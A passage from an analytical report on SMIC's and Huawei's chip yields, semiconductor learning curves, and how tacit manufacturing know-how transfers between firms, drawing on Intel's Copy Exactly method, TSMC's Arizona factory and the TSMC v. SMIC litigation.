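Suppose, for illustration, that 20 identical cores take up 60% of a 400 mm² die and the other 40% is circuitry that has to work. At 0.26 defects per cm², the essential circuitry works 66% of the time and all 20 cores work 54% of the time, which multiply to the original 35%. The chance that no more than one core is defective is 88%, so if Huawei accepts dies with one core switched off, 58% become usable. One wafer then provides 41 accelerators instead of 25, and each loses at most 5% of its computing power. Accepting a second bad core raises the usable share only to 64%, because most of the remaining failures are in the essential circuitry.

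A reported yield is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it includes dies that work with some cores disabled. In 2024 a widely repeated report said that four out of five of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were defective. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* pointed out that translations differed on whether those chips were unusable or could still work with some cores disabled. It also argued that the true yield was probably higher than 20%, since a yield that low would make the processor uneconomic. If the report meant that only one in five chips was free of defects, Huawei could have been selling many of the others.

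Huawei may be doing something similar with the Ascend 950PR. The chip is specified at 2 petaflops, or 2 quadrillion operations a second, at 4-bit precision, but the first card to use it delivers only 1.56 petaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. Switched-off cores would explain the 22% shortfall, but so would a lower clock speed to save power.

### Making sense of the reported yields

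SMIC does not publish its yields, so the available figures come from analysts and anonymous sources. Krish Sankar of TD Cowen, quoted by LaPedus, said in mid-2025 that SMIC's 7 nm yield had reached 60–70%, up from less than 40% in late 2023. Sankar was discussing Huawei's phone shipments, so the figures presumably refer to Kirin processors. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had risen from 20% to nearly 40% in a year. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, identify the process as N+2 and give Huawei's target as 60%. Bloomberg also gives a figure for Cambricon.

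The table converts each figure into the Poisson yield of a 400 mm² die with the same defect density. Where a report doesn't give the chip's area, the table uses an assumed area.

| Date | Chip and process | Die area | Reported yield | Equivalent at 400 mm² | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Kirin, N+2 | 107 mm² | Under 40% | Under 4% | TD Cowen, in LaPedus |
| Mid-2024 | Ascend 910B, N+2 | 665 mm² | 20% | 38% | Tom's Hardware |
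| Early 2025 | Ascend 910C, N+2 | 665 mm² | Nearly 40% | 58% | Financial Times, in TrendForce |
| Mid-2025 | Kirin, N+2 | 137 mm² | 60–70% | 23–35% | TD Cowen, in LaPedus |
| Mid-2025 | Pilot line, "5.5 nm" | 140 mm² (assumed) | Under 20% | 1% or less | TD Cowen, in LaPedus |
| Late 2025 | Cambricon's largest, N+2 | 800 mm² (assumed) | About 20% | 45% | Bloomberg, in Tom's Hardware |

Several of these reports disagree much less than they seem to. A factory with 0.26 defects per cm² would have a yield of 70% on Kirin dies and 18% on 910B dies, so reports of 70% and 20% yields at SMIC could both describe the same production line. Cambricon's 20% implies a slightly lower defect density than the Kirin figures do, but modest defect clustering or some salvaged dies would account for the difference.

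The 910C's 40% yield is harder to reconcile with the other figures because it implies that phone dies were yielding about 83% in early 2025, well above what TD Cowen reported a few months later. Huawei may have been counting dies with cores switched off as working. The figure may also not describe SMIC alone, since the 910C contains TSMC dies. The phone figures are more useful for estimating SMIC's defect density.

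LaPedus also quotes the consultant Sam Wang's yield estimates for a Huawei phone processor, a medium accelerator and a large accelerator. On a 7 nm-class process, they fall from 46% for the phone processor to 25% for the large accelerator. On a 5 nm-class process, they fall from 36% to 15%. Wang's estimates rest on "certain assumptions", and they fall much less with die size than the Poisson model predicts. Under that model, a process that yielded 46% on a 137 mm² phone chip would yield 10% at 400 mm² and 2% at 665 mm². Unless Wang's large accelerator is surprisingly small, the estimates must assume very strong defect clustering or a good deal of salvage.

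Comparisons with TSMC have the same problem, because the ratio between two factories' yields depends on the die. In early 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC's 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's and that its prices for 5 nm and 7 nm were 40–50% higher, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. If SMIC had 0.26 defects per cm² and TSMC had 0.1, SMIC would get 80% of TSMC's yield on a phone chip and about a third of it on a 910B. The later industry rumour about SMIC's 5 nm costs and yields uses nearly the same numbers, so it may be based on this report and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

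Claims about SMIC's "5 nm" yield are the least reliable. A 2025 Korean press report, reposted on SemiWiki, gave an expected yield of about 30%. Wccftech covered a rumour of 60–70%, which another tipster promptly dismissed as invented. TD Cowen's figure of under 20% is the best starting point of the three because it comes from a named analyst and describes a pilot line, where poor yields are normal.

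### Whether N+3 is good enough for accelerators

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (17 March 2026) argued that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. TechInsights expected low yields because the process was new and relied on DUV, and because such chips are much larger than phone processors. It thought China might continue anyway out of national pride.

TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* reports that Huawei launched the Ascend 950PR three days later. Within a week of the launch, RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026) reported that customer tests had gone well and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the chip, at 50,000 to 70,000 yuan per chip. Tom's Hardware says that SMIC makes it on the N+3 process and that Huawei is aiming for about 750,000 chips in 2026.

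Huawei could meet this target even with a very poor yield. Meeting it would show that Huawei can get enough wafers, but not that SMIC's yield is good, so it would not necessarily refute TechInsights. At 20 finished accelerators per wafer, 750,000 would take 37,500 wafers, or about 3,100 a month. If only 10% of dies worked, Huawei would need about 11,000 wafers a month, still less than a quarter of the 45,000 a month that SemiAnalysis estimated for SMIC's advanced processes at the end of 2025.

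Profit is a better test of viability, and the 910C provides a rough benchmark. The Financial Times reported that the Ascend line first became profitable when the yield reached nearly 40%, so it was presumably losing money at 20%. With 80 sites per wafer and two dies per accelerator, that puts break-even between 8 and 16 accelerators per wafer. The Ascend 950 would match that output at a yield between 11% and 22%. Its break-even yield is probably somewhat higher, because N+3 needs more patterning steps and its wafers must cost more. But strong demand has reportedly raised the 950PR's price by about 20%, which lowers the yield Huawei needs.

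The example's 35% would be well above this threshold, but it comes from an assumed yield on N+2, and no public report gives a yield for the Ascend 950. A yield of 11–22% at 400 mm² corresponds to roughly 46–59% for the Kirin 9030, the phone chip that SMIC makes on N+3. If TD Cowen's "5.5 nm" pilot line was N+3, as seems likely, SMIC's yield was below 20% in mid-2025, far below what it needed. The Kirin 9030 has since gone on sale in a flagship phone, which suggests that the yield has improved considerably, though Huawei could have accepted a loss on it.

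In May, TechInsights itself took a more favourable view in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), which said that smaller dies with advanced packaging would allow reasonable yields, large volumes and commercial viability. The March argument holds up well for dies near the maximum size of about 850 mm², which would yield about 11% at the example's defect density. It is much weaker for the 400 mm² dies that Huawei chose.

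Huawei's next accelerator should provide better evidence about yield. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 960, due in 2027, to stay on N+3, but Huawei plans for it to double the 950's performance. Most of that gain will have to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Larger dies would suggest that SMIC has reduced its defect density. If Huawei instead adds more dies of about 400 mm², yield is probably still limiting what it can build.

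## Estimating how fast yield and cost improve

A yield figure describes one moment, and new processes usually start badly. To forecast when SMIC will reach a given yield or cost, a forecaster also needs to know how quickly a chipmaker improves with practice. Economists describe this with a learning curve:

C = C1 × Q^(−b)

C is the cost of making one more unit, C1 is the cost of the first unit, Q is the number of units made so far, and b determines how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall in unit cost per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% means 2^(−b) is 0.8, so b is about 0.32. At that rate, if the first chip cost $100, the second would cost $80, the fourth $64 and the thousandth about $11.

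Much of the fall in a chip's cost comes from yield. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of output can be defective early in a chip's life, and less than 10% once the producer has enough experience. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its dies work, so this improvement alone would cut the cost of each working chip to about a ninth.

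The formula depends on cumulative output, not time. At a 20% learning rate, cumulative output must double 3.1 times to halve the cost. A factory that has made 50,000 wafers and makes another 50,000 every year would take almost eight years to get there. If it made 50,000 in the next year and then doubled its annual output every year, it would take just over three. Forecasting learning therefore requires forecasting production, and anything that holds down SMIC's output also slows its learning. Imported chips might do so by taking SMIC's orders, but only if it has spare capacity.

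### Evidence from memory chips

Irwin and Klenow also produced the best-known estimate of how fast chipmakers learn. They studied seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992, from 4-kilobit to 16-megabit chips. The accepted learning rate at the time was 28%, which they traced to a comparison of average chip prices with total output between 1964 and 1975. That comparison did not account for anything else that might have lowered prices.

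They had quarterly shipments for 32 firms but no figures for costs. Prices are a poor substitute, because the first firm to sell a new chip can charge well above cost and loses that power as competitors arrive. To remove this effect, Irwin and Klenow assumed that firms compete by choosing how much to produce. A firm's market share then determines its profit margin, and its cost is

c = p × (1 − s/1.8)

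where p is the market price, s is the firm's market share and 1.8 is the assumed elasticity of demand, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises sales by 1.8%. A firm with 36% of the market would have a cost equal to 80% of the price, and a firm with 9% would have a cost equal to 95% of it. Strictly, c is the production cost minus the value of the experience that the firm gains by making the chip, since a firm that expects to learn will accept a lower price now.

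They then estimated how this cost fell as a firm's experience grew. To find out whose production counted as experience, they defined it as

E = own output + h × output of other firms in the same country + f × output of firms abroad

If h and f were both zero, firms would learn only from their own production. If both were one, every firm would learn as much from a chip made by another firm as from one it made itself.

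The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 14% to 29% across the generations. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip as from a rival making one (the average weights on rivals' production were 0.28 for domestic rivals and 0.32 for foreign ones), and being in the same country as the rival didn't help. Japanese firms learned at the same speed as everyone else, although many people in the industry believed they learned faster. Spillovers, the learning that one firm gains from another's production, still mattered a great deal in total because the rest of the industry had typically made more than three times as many chips as any single firm. A typical firm therefore owed more of its experience to its rivals' production than to its own.

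Experience with one generation helped substantially with the next in only two of the seven cases, from 4-kilobit to 16-kilobit chips and from 256-kilobit to 1-megabit chips. This fits the industry's history, because seven newcomers successfully entered the 64-kilobit market just as five established firms left it.

The learning rate is more robust than the spillover weights. When Irwin and Klenow varied the assumed elasticity between 1.4 and 2.2, the average learning rate stayed within half a percentage point of 20%, but the weight on foreign output ranged from 0.23 to 0.40. They also couldn't tell how the knowledge spread, which anyone who wants to block spillovers would need to know. They tested whether joint venture partners learned more from each other than unconnected firms did, but the results were too imprecise to tell.

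### How much the rival gains from the leader's experience

Suppose the leader has made 1,000 units with a process, the rival has made 50, and the learning rate is 20%. If each learns only from its own production, the leader has 20 times as much experience, and the rival's cost is 20^0.32, or about 2.6, times the leader's.

If a third of each firm's experience reaches the other, the leader has the equivalent of 1,017 units of experience and the rival has 383, most of it from the leader. The ratio of the leader's experience to the rival's falls from 20 to 2.65, and the rival's cost is about 1.4 times the leader's. If both pay the same for a processed wafer and the leader's yield is 80%, the rival's yield would be about 58%, compared with about 31% without spillovers.

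If the flow of knowledge stopped, the rival's cost would not immediately return to 2.6 times the leader's, because its engineers would keep what they already knew. Suppose the exchange ends today, and the leader then makes another 1,000 units and the rival another 50. The leader would have 2,017 units of experience and the rival 433. The rival's cost would be 1.6 times the leader's, whereas it would have stayed at 1.4 times if the exchange had continued. Restricting know-how therefore works slowly, and it holds the rival back more on a new process than on one it has already half learned.

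### What makes a factory improve

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that improvement comes from deliberate work to raise yields and reduce costs, not automatically from production, as the learning curve can make it appear. An earlier version of their study, summarised in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996), tracked the defect densities of new processes in factories around the world. Defect densities fell faster when managers assigned more engineers to experiments and problem-solving, even after allowing for the growth in volume.

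Chipmakers often develop a new process in a special facility and then move it to a high-volume factory. Hatch and Mowery found that some knowledge is lost in the move because it applies only to the place where the engineers gained it. Firms did better when they had a dedicated development facility, when it was close to the factory, and when both used the same equipment. Hatch and Mowery also found that introducing a new process slows learning on older ones because it draws engineers away to fix its problems.

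These results suggest two difficulties for SMIC. Engineers working on N+3 are not improving N+2, which SMIC still uses to make many of Huawei's chips. Switching from imported to Chinese machines would be like moving to a factory with different equipment, so SMIC would lose some of what it had learned even if the new machines were just as good. But SMIC can partly make up for low volume by assigning more engineers to a process, an effect that a learning curve based only on output would leave out.

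Appleyard and colleagues report that factories that began with very high defect densities struggled to catch up with those that began with low ones, especially on the most advanced processes. They attribute this to the time know-how takes to spread through technical journals and engineers changing jobs. They also calculated what low yields cost the makers of 4-megabit DRAM, using eight real processes and an assumed price per wafer. A chip would have cost about $15 if every die had worked. One early producer with a poor yield paid almost $14 more per chip than the producer with the best yield. The gap between producers narrowed but had not closed after three years.

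### Evidence from foundries

Goldberg and colleagues' study of industrial policy, revised in February 2026, estimates a separate learning rate for foundries because they work so differently from memory makers. It uses a survey in which chip designers without factories reported what they paid for wafers between 2004 and 2019. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers such firms bought. It gives each foundry's country but not its name, so the model treats each country as a single producer, in effect TSMC for Taiwan and SMIC for China.

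The estimated learning rate depends heavily on which output a foundry is assumed to learn from. If it learns only from its own output on the same process, the estimate is 4.5%. Including its other processes raises the estimate to 12.4%, and also including foreign foundries raises it to 22.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 28%.

The differences come from how latecomers set their prices. At 90 nm, Chinese wafers started at much lower prices than Taiwanese and Japanese wafers had, and their price then fell slowly. Chinese foundries appear to have learned very little from practice if the model omits spillovers, but including spillovers makes the low starting price evidence that they had already learned from the foundries that went first. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule out early subsidies as another explanation for that price. But they found that latecomers in other countries priced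 their wafers in the same way, which makes an explanation specific to China less likely.

In the full model, a foundry learns about a seventh as much from foreign output as from its own output on the same process, and a little under a fifth as much from its work on other processes. The learning from other processes is more encouraging for SMIC than the memory results, since SMIC has made older chips for decades, but TSMC has made far more of them. Recent experience is probably worth the most. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that chipmakers with production experience on one generation were more likely to adopt the next, but found no such link for experience on older generations.

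The foundry estimates have changed a great deal between versions. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024) summarises the first version, which used data up to 2015 and put the learning rate at 3.4%, or 4.7% when a foundry could learn from its other processes. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, a set of slides from October 2025 by Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues (2025), put the rate at 44% with all spillovers included (confidence interval 21% to 60%), but four months later the estimate was half as large.

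The table applies these estimates to the same example, in which the leader has 1,000 units of experience and the rival has 50. It leaves out experience with other processes.

| Estimate | Learning rate | Weight on the other firm's output | Rival's cost as a multiple of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin and Klenow, memory | 20% | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| Goldberg and colleagues, 2026, own output only | 4.5% | None | 1.2 |
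| Goldberg and colleagues, 2026, with spillovers | 22% | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| Goldberg and colleagues, 2025, with spillovers | 44% | 0.05 | 6.8 |

Two versions of one study, using the same survey, put the rival's cost at 1.8 and 6.8 times the leader's. The later figure deserves more weight because its confidence interval is narrower and its learning rate is close to the one for memory. Still, none of these numbers is a measured constant. Combining the learning rate from one row with the spillover weight from another would also be a mistake, because the two values in each row were estimated together.

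The agreement between 20% for memory and 22% for foundries is weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies measured different prices. Irwin and Klenow used the price of a working chip, which falls when yields rise. The foundry survey used the price of a wafer. Foundries and their customers share the risk of low yields (one contract with TSMC guaranteed a yield of 65% on the first 300 wafers), so when yields rise above the guaranteed level, part of the benefit goes to the customer and is not reflected in the wafer price. The foundry figure may therefore omit much of the yield improvement that matters most for counting accelerators.

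The spillover estimate also comes from a period when SMIC could buy most foreign equipment and work with many foreign customers. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that customers and toolmakers carried much of the knowledge between chipmakers. A designer could take a solution developed with one foundry to another, and ASML could use what it learned at TSMC in its work with other chipmakers. Huawei was well placed to bring solutions from TSMC to SMIC until it lost access to TSMC in 2020. In slides from March 2025, Goldberg and colleagues say there is "no guarantee" that such learning would emerge in a fragmented industry. A weight of 0.14 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for N+3 and its successors.

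### Separating experience from the passage of time

Cumulative output rises over time. While a chipmaker gains experience, its suppliers also sell it better machines and purer chemicals, and researchers publish new results. A learning curve that leaves out time will attribute all of this progress to the chipmaker's experience.

Irwin and Klenow tested for this by adding a time trend to their model. The average learning rate hardly changed, falling to 18%, but the rates for some generations changed a lot. The rate fell from 18% to 1% for 1-megabit chips and from 16% to 7% for 16-megabit chips, but rose from 19% to 32% for 4-megabit chips. They also cite a 1992 study by the economist Harald Gruber, which found no significant learning in DRAM after allowing for time and current output. The average of 20% therefore looks fairly solid, but it is a poor basis for forecasting any single generation,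 such as N+3.

How fast China can improve depends on which explanation is right. If practice lowers costs, SMIC can improve by making more wafers. If costs fell mainly because of better equipment, SMIC will improve only as fast as it can obtain that equipment, and forecasts based on the historical learning rate will be too optimistic.

Learning curves also assume that a firm never loses experience. *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry* reviews conflicting studies on whether aircraft makers do. Lockheed seems to have lost experience on its L-1011 airliner when production slowed, while researchers found virtually no forgetting at McDonnell Douglas. If a lack of spare parts stopped some of SMIC's lines for months, the company's total output to date might overstate what its workers still knew.

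### Defects that practice does not remove

A die must survive every operation in the process, so overall yield is the product of the yields of the individual steps. In a process with 500 operations, fewer than 1% of dies survive if each step yields 99%, 61% survive if each yields 99.9%, and 95% survive if each yields 99.99%. Yield therefore improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. *Yield learning curve models in semiconductor manufacturing* (2013) calculates a factory's yield from its individual steps in this way and finds that the resulting S-shaped curve fits practice better. A forecast that assumes a constant learning rate will be too optimistic at the start of a process and near the end.

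The same arithmetic shows why SMIC's reliance on multipatterning is a lasting handicap. Suppose, for illustration, that a process without EUV needs 700 operations instead of 500. If 99.9% of dies still survive each operation, the yield is 50% instead of 61%. To reach 61%, SMIC would have to cut failures at each operation by 29%. If failures fell by 20% with each doubling of experience, this would take one and a half doublings, so SMIC would need almost three times the leader's experience, and each wafer would still cost more.

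More production may not remove the remaining defects. KLA (2018), an American maker of inspection equipment, says that mature factories have eliminated nearly all the systematic causes of yield loss. Most of what remains is random defects from the machines and the factory environment. Engineers learn a lot from the first few thousand wafers that fail for the same reason, but much less from particles that land at random. Reducing those particles takes cleaner machines or more inspection.

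### Applying the curve to SMIC

TD Cowen's yield figures for Huawei's N+2 phone chips rose from under 40% in late 2023 to 60–70% in mid-2025, which offers a rough check on the 20% learning rate. The later chip was larger, and the earlier yield would have been at most 31% on a die of its size. For a die that size, working dies per wafer at least roughly doubled. If the wafers cost the same, the cost of each working die fell by about half or a little more.

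At a 20% learning rate, an improvement of that size requires 8 to 13 times as much experience. This is plausible because N+2 had just entered mass production for phones in 2023, and SMIC greatly expanded its capacity over the next two years. This is only a loose test, since SMIC doesn't publish its output by process and extra engineers could have produced the same improvement with fewer wafers.

Improvement on N+2 should now be much slower. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by a third in 2026. If cumulative output on N+2 grew at that rate, it would take about two and a half years to double, whereas the earlier improvement required at least three doublings in less than two years. N+3 has more room to improve because it is newer, and it should benefit from its similarity to N+2. According to the slides by Goldberg and colleagues, TSMC told investors that an improved version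 of its 7 nm process would "ride on N7 learning".

Accelerator forecasts are better made by projecting defect density first and then calculating yield for the specific die size. Halving defect density from 0.26 to 0.13 per cm² would raise the yield of a 137 mm² phone chip from 70% to 84%, cutting the cost of a working die by 16%. For a 400 mm² accelerator die, yield would rise from 35% to 59%, and the cost would fall by 41%. A learning rate fitted to Huawei's phone chips will therefore understate how much its accelerators gain from the same drop in defect density.

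## Judging which know-how can be copied

Irwin and Klenow could not tell how knowledge spreads between chipmakers. The route matters for estimating SMIC's progress, because a stolen file, a newly hired engineer and a year of running wafers provide different knowledge, and export controls affect each differently.

In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie distinguishes explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, so they can store it, copy it and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot, so they pass it on mainly by working together. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell", a line quoted in Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Polanyi's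 purpose was political. He wanted to show that governments could not plan science because they could never possess what working scientists knew.

How a rival can acquire unwritten know-how depends on why it is unwritten. If nobody recorded a detail because nobody noticed that it mattered, a good measurement may reveal it. If the know-how is a skill that cannot be written down, the rival has to practise it or hire someone who has.

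### Working from documents alone

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and researchers elsewhere tried to build their own. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how seven British laboratories tried to build the laser. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried and some had internal reports as well as published articles. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, often repeatedly, or had exchanged staff with it.

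In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later explained one of the failures. A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to an electrode, but not how long the connection should be. People working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the electrode too long. The lead's inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, as they had seen there.

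The laboratories with working lasers didn't always know what mattered either. One supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossibly difficult. Yet lasers worked at another laboratory that filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and at an American one that used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Competition made the know-how harder to pass on, because some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and a visitor who lacks the know-how doesn't know what to ask.

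Collins left open the possibility that documents could be enough, and he allowed that someone might reinvent the laser without help. The laboratories he studied were also small. A state-backed chipmaker like SMIC can fund thousands of failed attempts, so missing know-how is more likely to delay it than to stop it.

Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for an effort on that scale. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing them. If every designer retired without training a successor, the weapons would, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented", and a later programme would have to redo much of the work of inventing them. Physicists initially badly underestimated this work. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los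 Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, because the job would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff.

The Soviet Union had documents about the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but according to Dennis it still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. This comparison probably understates the documents' value, because the Soviet programme also had to build an entire nuclear industry. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a better test because it had an existing industry behind it as well as all of Los Alamos's written knowledge. Its first two tests failed, but its designers were deliberately trying new designs and materials, so the failures are better evidence about departing from a known design than about copying one.

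Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will cause more early failures, raise costs and add time. The disadvantage can also shrink as a technology matures. PCR, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Similarly, a chipmaker that can buy a toolmaker's newest machine gets some of its rivals' know-how with it, while one that cannot must acquire both the machine and the know-how some other way.

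### What is hard to write down in a chip factory

An advanced chip needs hundreds of process steps on dozens of different machines, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. Each step has a recipe of temperatures, pressures, gas flows and times. Recipes can be written down and fit on a memory stick, but how the settings affect one another is much harder to record. If a process had 500 steps with only two settings each, almost 500,000 pairs of settings might interact. No factory could test them all, so engineers learn about most of the important ones when something goes wrong.

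Many of the conditions that matter aren't in the recipe. By the 1990s Intel's engineers had found that barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinse water affected their results. In one case the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. The laser builders had the same kind of problem with their capacitor lead, but chipmaking has far more places where such a problem can go unnoticed.

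Tracing a fault to its source takes a different kind of experience. A defect may not show until weeks after the step that caused it, when the wafer has passed through many other machines. An engineer who has seen the same pattern of failures can go straight to the likely machine, while a newcomer has to rule out the others one by one. The AI Futures Project suggests that Chinese engineering teams may be less able to tell whether a problem comes from the lithography machine or from another step. Low yields make this harder because they leave fewer good wafers to test on. Graduates alone will not fill this gap. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in a study of the American workforce that factories often lack people with job-specific skills and struggle to retain them, rather than simply lacking people with degrees.

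Chipmakers and toolmakers share some of the know-how. A new machine usually still needs a lot of work when it reaches the factory, so engineers from both companies run wafers, study the failures and adjust the machine and the process together. The TSMC director responsible for EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team". CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* says that this refinement takes years, and that Chinese toolmakers have struggled to find chipmakers willing to do it with them.

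Export controls have since given Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to cooperate, but apparently not a strong enough one yet. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chip* describes a joint television appearance in May 2026 by SMIC founder Richard Chang and Gerald Yin, who runs the toolmaker AMEC. They asked Chinese chipmakers to give domestic machines more trial time on production lines. A chipmaker that agrees loses output from those lines, but any chipmaker that later buys the improved machine benefits too.

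### Copying without understanding

Intel found a way to move a process between factories without first working out which details mattered. At its 1-micron (1,000 nm) generation, it had let new factories change the process. Two factories already making other products altered the equipment and recipes to suit themselves, then spent months catching up. In effect, every factory repeated the same learning curve. At the next generation, 0.8 micron, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and matching the original yield took about a year. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998) concludes that uncontrolled improvements by engineers can limit output while a process is moving into production.

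Intel introduced a method called Copy Exactly for its 0.5-micron generation. Engineers had to reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them, unless an exact copy was physically impossible or a change offered an overwhelming advantage. The rule was unpopular with people whose training had rewarded them for improving things. In a talk transcribed as STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), an Intel executive recalls being asked whether the 21 people at a meeting could vote on it. He replied that they could, but that he had 22 votes. The factories eventually had the same paint and floor tiles.

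The engineers checked each copy in a fixed order:

1. They compared what went into each machine, such as gas flows and pressures.
2. They compared the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film.
3. They compared small test structures built on the wafer.
4. They compared the finished chips.

If something didn't match, they had to find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting another setting, because the adjustment might disturb something nobody was measuring. Later improvements had to go into every factory at the same time, normally within a week.

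Intel reports that two new 0.5-micron factories matched the development line's yield, and that by the 0.25-micron generation new factories routinely did so from their first test wafers. When a subtle fault appeared in the chips' metal lines, engineers only had to check the few places where the copy differed from the original, and within a week they traced the fault to a typing error in a recipe. Intel compared successive generations rather than matched factories, so other improvements may have contributed, but without the new method it is hard to explain how the delay in matching yields fell from a year to almost nothing.

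Copy Exactly avoids the problem of tacit knowledge, because engineers who copy the length of every hose don't need to know which hose matters. But the method requires complete access to a working original and the same machines, and SMIC has neither for its next process. Even if SMIC obtained every recipe for TSMC's 5 nm process, it would still have to replace the EUV layers with multipatterning and learn for itself how the new steps interacted with the old ones. Copied recipes would have been much more useful at 14 nm and 7 nm, where SMIC could buy most of the machines that TSMC had used.

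### TSMC's factory in Arizona

Conditions for a transfer are most favourable when a company copies its own process. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and originally planned full production for 2024, according to insideHPC's *TSMC in Arizona Announces Higher Yields than Fabs in Taiwan* (2024). Gordon (2023) reports in *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* that in July 2023 the company expected full production to slip to 2025, and that its chairman said he might have to fly in engineers from Taiwan to help with construction. More than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers went to support the site on three-year assignments, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026).

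Once TSMC had installed the machines, progress was quick. Silicon UK's *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that in April 2024 the factory began running engineering wafers, which test the process before customers' orders begin. The wafers used TSMC's 4 nm process, a refinement of the 5 nm process it had run in Taiwan since 2020. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan* reports that in October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said the factory's yield was 4% better than at comparable sites in Taiwan. Wei expected volume production at the beginning of 2025.

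TSMC took about four years to get from the announcement to the first engineering wafers, then six months at most to match the yield of its plants in Taiwan. Most of the delay came from building the plant, installing equipment and finding workers, while moving the process itself took months.

TSMC gave the yield figure before volume production, when it was about to receive $6.6 billion from the American government, and did not say which chips or how many wafers the figure covered. Matching yield on early wafers is also easier than sustaining it at full output. Still, TSMC would have had difficulty hiding a large shortfall from customers for long.

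The Taiwanese engineers' assignments are now ending, though TSMC may try to extend them. If yields hold up after they go home, that will be better evidence that the American staff have learned the process than anything TSMC announced in 2024. Arizona gives a lower limit on replication time. With the same machines, full documentation and a thousand experienced people, transferring the know-how takes somewhat less than a year after the equipment is in place. SMIC should need considerably longer for a process of similar difficulty.

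### Transfers without the owner's consent

TSMC first sued SMIC in 2003, when SMIC was three years old, accusing it of infringing TSMC's patents and stealing its technology. According to China Economic Review's *Taiwan semiconductor firm wins legal battle with mainland rival*, SMIC agreed in 2005 to pay $175 million in a settlement that let it use TSMC's patents.

TSMC sued SMIC again in August 2006, alleging that SMIC had broken their settlement and was still using TSMC's trade secrets. According to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*, the complaint accused SMIC of copying stolen documents word for word, even "typographical error for typographical error". According to TSMC's summary (2007), a California court found in a preliminary order that year a "significant probability" that TSMC could establish that SMIC had kept TSMC's information and was using it in processes of 0.13 micron and smaller. A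 jury found against SMIC in November 2009. About a week later, SMIC settled for $200 million and roughly 8% of its shares, as RTTNews' *SMIC Settles Pending Lawsuits With TSMC* reports. TSMC's announcement, carried by CDRinfo, adds that SMIC had already paid $135 million and now accepted a judgment in TSMC's favour.

The documents probably helped SMIC get its early processes working, at a time when it could also buy the equipment to run them. How much time they saved SMIC is unknown. TSMC's expert witness valued the damage at about $1 billion, but that figure can't be converted into months. The copying did not give SMIC the ability to keep up by itself, and a decade after the verdict SMIC was still more than four years behind TSMC at 14 nm.

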